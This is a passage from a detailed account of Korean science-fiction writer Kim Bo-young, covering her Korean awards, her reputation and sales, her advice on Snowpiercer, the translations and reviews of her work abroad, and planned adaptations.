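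Feminism also explains better than AlphaGo why so many of the new readers were women. Kim is therefore probably right about the general cause, but the game backlash was only part of a wider movement. She may give it extra weight because it harmed her so much. Critics and publishers also credit a series of bestsellers by women, which fits the later rise in readership.

### The SF Awards

Kim has won the SF Award, the annual prize for published Korean SF, for three works. The award began in 2014 and ranks its winners. In 2021, for example, fifteen judges considered 766 works and chose three in each of five categories for grand prizes and lesser "excellence" awards, according to Kim's literary agency, Greenbook Agency (2021).

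| Work | Published | SF Award | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Seven Executioners* | 2013 | Probably 2014, novel | Probably grand prize |
| "The World's Fastest Person" | 2014 | Probably 2015, short fiction | Probably excellence award |
| "How Alike Are We" | 2017 | 2018, short fiction | Grand prize |

Only the last row is fully certain. Greenbook Agency's (2022) announcement of an anthology of winning stories lists "How Alike Are We" as the 2018 grand prize winner and Park Moon-young as the winner of the 2015 grand prize for short fiction. If "The World's Fastest Person" won an award in 2015, as its publication date suggests, that award must have been a lower one.

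This probably explains why sources disagree about the number of wins. Lim and KLWAVE list three, while Worlds Without End and Fantastic Fiction list two, perhaps because they include only grand prizes. An outdated biography is a less likely explanation, since the one on Worlds Without End mentions forthcoming books from HarperCollins, which acquired the rights in 2019 according to KLWAVE, after Kim had won all three. Three is the better figure if excellence awards count as wins.

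### Reputation and sales

Kim's reputation among critics has grown since 2014, when Bok contrasted Bae Myung-hoon's recognition in the literary world with Kim's support from SF readers. In a 2021 interview, the literary critic Lim told Kim that nobody could leave "How Alike Are We" out of a discussion of Korean literature's achievements in the 2010s, whether or not they liked SF. Interviewers have reason to be generous, but scholars were also taking the story seriously. Studies by Kang and Kim Eun-ju and by Heo appeared in the same journal of women's literature in successive years.

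Heo is less sure that the literary world has fully accepted the genre. An earlier scholar, Woo Mi-young, credited Kim and Bae with bringing SF into "universal fiction". Heo replies that this compliment shows how firm the boundary between the two still is.

There is less evidence about Kim's sales. KOCCA's *Greenbook Agency*, a trade listing, calls her "best-selling", and Tor Publishing Group says her work is widely popular in Korea. Neither gives figures, and both companies have an interest in selling her books. Yang cites a sales ranking for SF in 2022 that puts Kim Bo-young sixth, which makes her the third-highest Korean author on the list. Kim Choyeop holds first and third place, Cheon Seonran is second, and foreign authors are fourth and fifth. The ranking doesn't show how many copies she sold.

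Kim Choyeop began her career in 2017, thirteen years after Kim Bo-young's first prize. Her first collection, *If We Cannot Go at the Speed of Light* (2019), has sold more than 400,000 copies in Korea, according to Leung's (2026) review of the English translation. Leung says it appeals even to people who don't usually read SF, because it spends little time on scientific theory and concentrates on everyday feelings such as longing for an absent family. In *Women are writing the resurgence of sci-fi in Korea*, the organiser of the contest for new writers credits Kim Choyeop and Cheon Seonran with drawing in new female readers. Kim Bo-young also wants to reach newcomers, but in many of her stories they must first work out an unfamiliar world. This and the larger readership that Kim Choyeop helped to create may explain some of the difference in sales.

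Kim published *Tales of the Origin of Species* in 2023 and her book on writing in 2025. For the 2026 London Book Fair, Greenbook Agency (2026) offered foreign publishers her older fiction, including "The Prophet of Corruption" and a pairing of *Holier Than Heaven* with *A Plagued Sea*. None of her biographies lists a Korean prize after 2018.

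## "Snowpiercer", translations and readers abroad

Publishers outside Korea often introduce Kim by her connection to Bong Joon-ho, the director of *Parasite*. She advised him on his earlier film *Snowpiercer* (2013), two years before her fiction began to appear in English. Bong's praise for her writing now appears on the sales pages of several translations.

### The advice on "Snowpiercer"

The film is set on a train that carries the last humans endlessly around a frozen Earth. The poor passengers at the back revolt and fight their way towards the engine. KLWAVE calls Kim a script consultant for an early draft, the most precise description available of her role. She was not one of the film's main credited writers. The film's KMDb record, kept by the Korean Film Archive, credits the screenplay to Bong and the American writer Kelly Masterson, and the original story to the creators of a French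 comic, *Le Transperceneige*.

Neither Kim nor Bong seems to have explained publicly what she advised. Masterson doesn't mention her in Uproxx's *'Snowpiercer' writer Kelly Masterson on Chris Evans, Bong Joon-Ho and Harvey Weinstein*, an interview about writing the script. In that account, Bong thought of punishing rebels by freezing a limb outside the train, and Masterson developed two father figures, one at each end of the train. Masterson recalls joining before Bong knew what the story would be. If so, the draft Kim saw was probably an early version of their joint script, though Bong could have shown her something older.

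The film's frozen setting comes from the comic, which won a prize at the Angoulême festival in 1986, when Kim was about eleven. Her robot stories, written before the film, also describe a frozen Earth, but they are not the source of the setting.

Bong was probably praising *The Seven Executioners*, but he wrote of "her fiction", so publishers can attach the quotation to any of her books. It opens the catalogue entry KLWAVE's *I'm Waiting for You* and appears after a few introductory lines in the American publisher's description on NetGalley's *A Plagued Sea*. It also heads uklitag's *Stellar Odyssey*, a rights agency's page for another selection of her stories. *The Seven Executioners* itself has apparently not come out in English, so English readers find the quotation attached to her other books. SF in Translation's *A Plagued Sea by Kim Bo-Young, translated by Sophie Bowman* counts that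 novella as her third book in English, after two story collections.

### The route into English

Kim's first story in English was "An Evolutionary Myth", which the American online magazine *Clarkesworld* published in 2015. She was the first Korean SF writer to appear there, according to Park in *Kim Boyoung's SF Novel 'Dangsin-eul Gidarigo Isseo' Adapted into a Play*. The magazine later also published "How Alike Are We". In 2019 "Between Zero and One" appeared in *Readymade Bodhisattva*, her first translated story to appear in a book.

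| Date | Work | Publisher or magazine | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "An Evolutionary Myth" | *Clarkesworld* | Jihyun Park and Gord Sellar |
| 2019 | "Between Zero and One" | Kaya Press, in *Readymade Bodhisattva* | Eunhae Jo and Melissa Mei-Lin Chan |
| 2020 | "Whale Snows Down" | *Future Science Fiction Digest* | Sophie Bowman |
| April 2021 | *I'm Waiting for You and Other Stories* | HarperVoyager | Sophie Bowman and Sung Ryu |
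| May 2021 | *On the Origin of Species and Other Stories* | Kaya Press | Mainly Joungmin Lee Comfort and Sora Kim-Russell |
| August 2026 | *A Plagued Sea* | Tor Nightfire | Sophie Bowman |

HarperCollins, which owns HarperVoyager, bought the rights to three of Kim's novels in 2019, according to KLWAVE. These "novels" were probably short Korean books, because they came out in 2021 as a single volume with two pairs of linked stories. Reviewers count the stories differently because one of the four is only a brief spin-off.

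Kaya Press, a small publisher in Los Angeles, released the second collection, *On the Origin of Species and Other Stories*, a month later. Publishers Weekly called it a "dazzling English-language debut", although the HarperVoyager book was already out. The two publishers put her names in different orders, so library catalogues may list her as both Kim Bo-Young and Bo-Young Kim.

### A marriage proposal in fifteen letters

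Kim wrote "I'm Waiting for You" for a man who wanted a story he could use to propose. He was an old friend who sent her a polite email, according to Shelf Awareness' *I'm Waiting for You* (2021), which draws on Kim's author's note. KLWAVE describes him as a fan, but the author's note is the better source. Kim had never written a romance and did not expect to publish this one.

The groom recorded the story's first version on a cassette tape, and Kim's draft had cues for music. She told Lim that she chose letters because they sound like someone talking, and that she cut and condensed heavily in case the girlfriend got bored and left. The bride has no voice in the story because the groom was going to read all of it himself. The girlfriend accepted the proposal, and the couple contributed reminiscences to the English edition.

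The plot depends on relativity, which makes clocks on a very fast ship run slower than clocks on Earth. The narrator's fiancée has gone to Alpha Centauri with her family and will not be back for years. To shorten his wait, he boards a ship that goes round the Sun and back to where it started. Four years will pass on Earth, but only two months on board. Stiles, in *Cristy Stiles reviews I'm Waiting for You by Kim Bo-Young*, says this ship travels at the speed of light, but at exactly that speed no time would pass on board. A ratio of 24 to 1 requires a steady speed of about 99.9 percent of the speed of light.

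At that ratio, a one-month delay on board means two years pass on Earth. The bride's ship is late, so the groom changes to another, which is also late, and the wedding is delayed by centuries. He returns to an Earth ruined by climate collapse and civil unrest. The port where the two were to meet eventually disappears. He ends up living for years in a one-person spaceship, and Stiles begins to wonder whether he is still sending the letters.

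Kim applies physics less strictly to the passengers. Reaching such a speed and slowing down again within two months would subject them to a force of more than fifty times their own weight, which would kill them unless the ship could protect them. Kim's rule about main settings allows this, because without the ships there would be no story.

In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews I'm Waiting for You and Other Stories*, Wolfe notes that Joe Haldeman's novel *The Forever War* had already used space travel to help two lovers keep an appointment. He finds more to admire in the story's shift from near romantic comedy to elegy. That shift may partly reflect when Kim wrote the story. She told Lim that she kept thinking about the parents waiting for their children after the ferry *Sewol* sank in 2014 with hundreds of school pupils aboard.

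"On My Way to You" gives the bride's side in fifteen letters of her own. Unlike the groom, who has too little company, she travels among desperate people in ever more crowded ships and has to plot her way through factional quarrels and a mutiny. Stiles sees a reversal of the usual roles, since she acts and searches while he waits. Lim describes an AI in this story as the arbitrator who solves the crisis, while Wolfe counts AIs among those who can't or won't understand the bride's devotion. Both could be right, because an AI as Kim imagines it could settle a dispute logically without understanding why someone would cross centuries for a wedding.

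Bowman translated both stories. An early reader of her English version thought the groom wasn't masculine enough. According to Stiles, Bowman responded by trying to make him sound like "this particular man".

The other pair, "The Prophet of Corruption" and its spin-off "That One Life", follows immortal beings who call themselves Prophets. Every living thing is a fragment of these beings. They treat life on Earth as a school and return to it again and again in different bodies. Between lives they stay in the bardo, the Buddhist term for the state between death and rebirth. Aman wants to relieve suffering on Earth, which the older Prophet Naban regards as corruption.

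The Prophets have no gender, and Korean lets a writer leave gender out. Sung Ryu, who translated this pair, used the singular "they", which also suits beings who merge and divide. Kim told Lim that translators would have to deal with this difference between the languages more and more as Korean books reached readers abroad. It is a serious problem in "How Alike Are We", because one early "she" would give away the delayed revelation about the captain.

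### Reviews of the two collections

Wolfe calls the lovers' stories haunting, "if sentimental", and considers the Prophet stories less compelling as drama. He finds them more like an emerging cosmology than a plotted tale and compares them to William Blake's visionary poems. Stiles likes both pairs and singles out the contrast in scale between the lovers' stories, which make the cosmic personal, and the Prophet stories, where personal disputes take on a cosmic scale.

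Extracts on uklitag's page add praise from *Time* and a starred review from Kirkus, though an agency naturally chooses favourable lines. The extract from the *New York Times* is an unusual compliment, because its reviewer thought the book's purpose was less to present a set of narratives than to show the love and respect among the people who made it. The edition also contains a glossary and notes by the author and both translators, which supports this view.

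*On the Origin of Species and Other Stories* has seven stories and an essay. In the essay, Kim compares science in SF to breasts on a woman, because people assume that someone with breasts is a woman and that a story with science is SF. She says she didn't deliberately put science in her stories to make them SF, just as she didn't install her breasts. Her 2025 book on writing is much stricter about what an SF story may get wrong. The two views are compatible, since a writer can begin without a genre in mind and check the details afterwards.

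Marshall, writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books, found the essay a jarring opening but admired the book's range, and thought most of its stories make readers reconsider society and reality. A footnote explaining *ddeokppokki*, the spicy rice cakes that anyone living in Korea would know, amused him. The Shelf Awareness review *On the Origin of Species and Other Stories* (2021) describes the two robot stories as the most fascinating in the book.

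The collection made the longlist for the 2021 National Book Award for Translated Literature but was not a finalist. This is still Kim's most important recognition outside Korea, and it went to the small press's book rather than HarperCollins's.

*What Has Passed and What Is to Come* (Marshall, 2023) calls Kim the best-known Korean SF author in the English-speaking world but gives no evidence for the ranking. Bora Chung, whose collection *Cursed Bunny* was shortlisted for the 2022 International Booker Prize, has a strong rival claim if her mixture of horror and fantasy counts as SF. The review appeared in a magazine of the Literature Translation Institute of Korea, which also runs KLWAVE and pays for translations of Kim's books. It places "An Evolutionary Myth" in second-century Goguryeo, correcting the fifteenth-century date in Marshall's first review.

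### *A Plagued Sea*

Kim's third book in English is a 112-page horror novella that Alma published in Korea in 2020 as 역병의 바다. Muyoung, a security officer, takes her young niece Hyun on holiday to the seaside village of Haewon just as an earthquake strikes. A disease then spreads through the village, and the government seals it off. Victims develop bulging eyes, flaking skin and long limbs. Three years later, Muyoung believes Hyun is dead and drags people who break quarantine back to their homes. Then a researcher named Ha Woojin arrives to study the disease.

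Kim wrote the book as a homage to the American horror writer H.P. Lovecraft, for the project *Lovecraft Reanimated*. In Lovecraft's "The Shadow over Innsmouth", a visitor to a decaying port finds that its people are part human and part sea creature, then learns that he is descended from them. Kim's main character is a resident, not a visitor. According to SF in Translation, she agonised over what cosmic horror was, and found her way into the story by thinking about how individual characters experience such horror.

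Many readers now see racism in Lovecraft's disgust at mixed ancestry. KLWAVE says that Kim's novella pays homage to his "racist, patriarchal worldview", presumably meaning that she reverses it. The plot partly supports this reading. The disease seems to transform people rather than kill them, and some of the supposed dead, including Hyun, are prisoners in the hospital's basement, so much of the horror comes from what the healthy do to the sick. But Kim also includes a real monster off the coast, which Muyoung sets out to destroy, and some of the villagers were never human.

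Hong (2026), in *A Plagued Sea*, says the book came out before the COVID-19 lockdowns. This is misleading, since the pandemic began while Kim was still writing. She told Lim that until then she had used plague and leprosy as her models. The lockdown in the book must come from news abroad or her imagination, since South Korea still had not had one when she spoke to Lim in 2021.

The reviews are warm, with some reservations. Hong found the novella "thoroughly chilling" and thought readers did not need to know Lovecraft. Books, Bones & Buffy enjoyed the rotting fish and crumbling houses but called the plot "fairly thin" in *A Plagued Sea by Kim Bo-young review* (2026). In a bookseller's short notice, *A Plagued Sea by Kim Bo-Young*, Kelly read the novella as a story about a government abandoning its citizens.

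The SF in Translation reviewer praises the fierce, lyrical ending but wonders why Bowman translated the titles of two fortune-telling texts and left a third in Korean. The reviewer, who admits to knowing little about Korean traditions, would have liked a footnote. Marshall, who lives in Seoul, had the opposite reaction to the rice cakes, so publishers are unlikely to please both.

### Europe

The Turin publisher add editore has brought out three of Kim's books. The first, *L'origine delle specie* (2023), has the same eight pieces as the Kaya Press collection, but Federica Amodio translated them directly from the Korean. Giulia Donati's translation of the novella *A Plagued Sea*, titled *Il mare infetto*, came out in 2025, a year before the English edition. The novella opens with a letter to the president, though the letter writer isn't sure the president is the right person to receive it.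 Doppiozero, an Italian review, places this opening in an old tradition of framing a strange tale as testimony.

The third Italian book, *Odissea stellare*, came out in September 2026. Fantascienza.com's *Odissea coreana* welcomed it but thought the title strange and rather 1970s. The title comes from the *Stellar Odyssey* trilogy, which Kim published in Korea in 2020. The trilogy differs substantially from *I'm Waiting for You*, the book English readers may know. It keeps the two lovers' stories but replaces the Prophets with "People Journeying to the Future", in which a man born on a spaceship travels towards the end of the universe.

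Rivages published the trilogy in French as *L'Odyssée des étoiles* in October 2023. According to Margins' *L'Odyssée des étoiles*, it was the first Korean SF novel to appear in France, though it consists of three linked novellas. Polish and Portuguese editions followed in 2025. None of these publishers has released sales figures, but Goodreads' *L'Odyssée des étoiles > Editions* suggests a modest readership. The French edition averages 3.45 out of five from 62 ratings and the Polish one 3.74 from 38, too few to indicate much about what most readers think.

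Kim has been more visible at festivals. Lee (2026) reports in *Korean sci-fi writers bring imaginative worlds to major French festival* that Les Utopiales, an international SF festival in Nantes, invited her in 2023 and again in 2026. The 2026 programme had about 280 participants and 124 events, seven of them with Kim and two other Korean writers, Park Seo-ryeon and Dolgi Min. The three were then due to meet readers on 2 November at a Paris bookshop, where the organisers planned to feature *De l'origine des espèces*, another French edition of Kim's work. The translation institute supported the French editions and announced the visit.

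Later that month, the Italian magazine Panorama published an interview with Kim by Marianna Baroli. Its headline quotes her as saying that if martial law had succeeded, she could not have answered the questions. She was referring to December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and parliament voted it down within hours. The interview is part of a series on seven Korean writers. In *Mostri, spade laser e amori oltre la morte*, Baroli (2026) argues that foreign readers are starting to value Korean literature for the variety of its voices, and that the novelist Han Kang's 2024 Nobel Prize cannot represent all of them.

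### From cassette to film

The Korean theatre company Dolpagoo scheduled a stage adaptation of "I'm Waiting for You" for four days in July 2020 at a small theatre in Seoul. Kim wrote the story for one man to read aloud, which made it an obvious choice for the stage.

A Hollywood feature film version is at an early stage. The American screenwriter Eric Roth is developing it, according to uklitag and news reports from early December 2026. Piwoński (2026), in *Współtwórca Diuny i kultowego Forresta Gumpa adaptuje koreańskie science fiction*, reports that Roth, who won an Oscar for *Forrest Gump* and co-wrote Denis Villeneuve's first *Dune* film, will write the adaptation. The Russian site Lifehacker names Wiip and Anthology Studios as the production companies but mentions no director, cast or release date.
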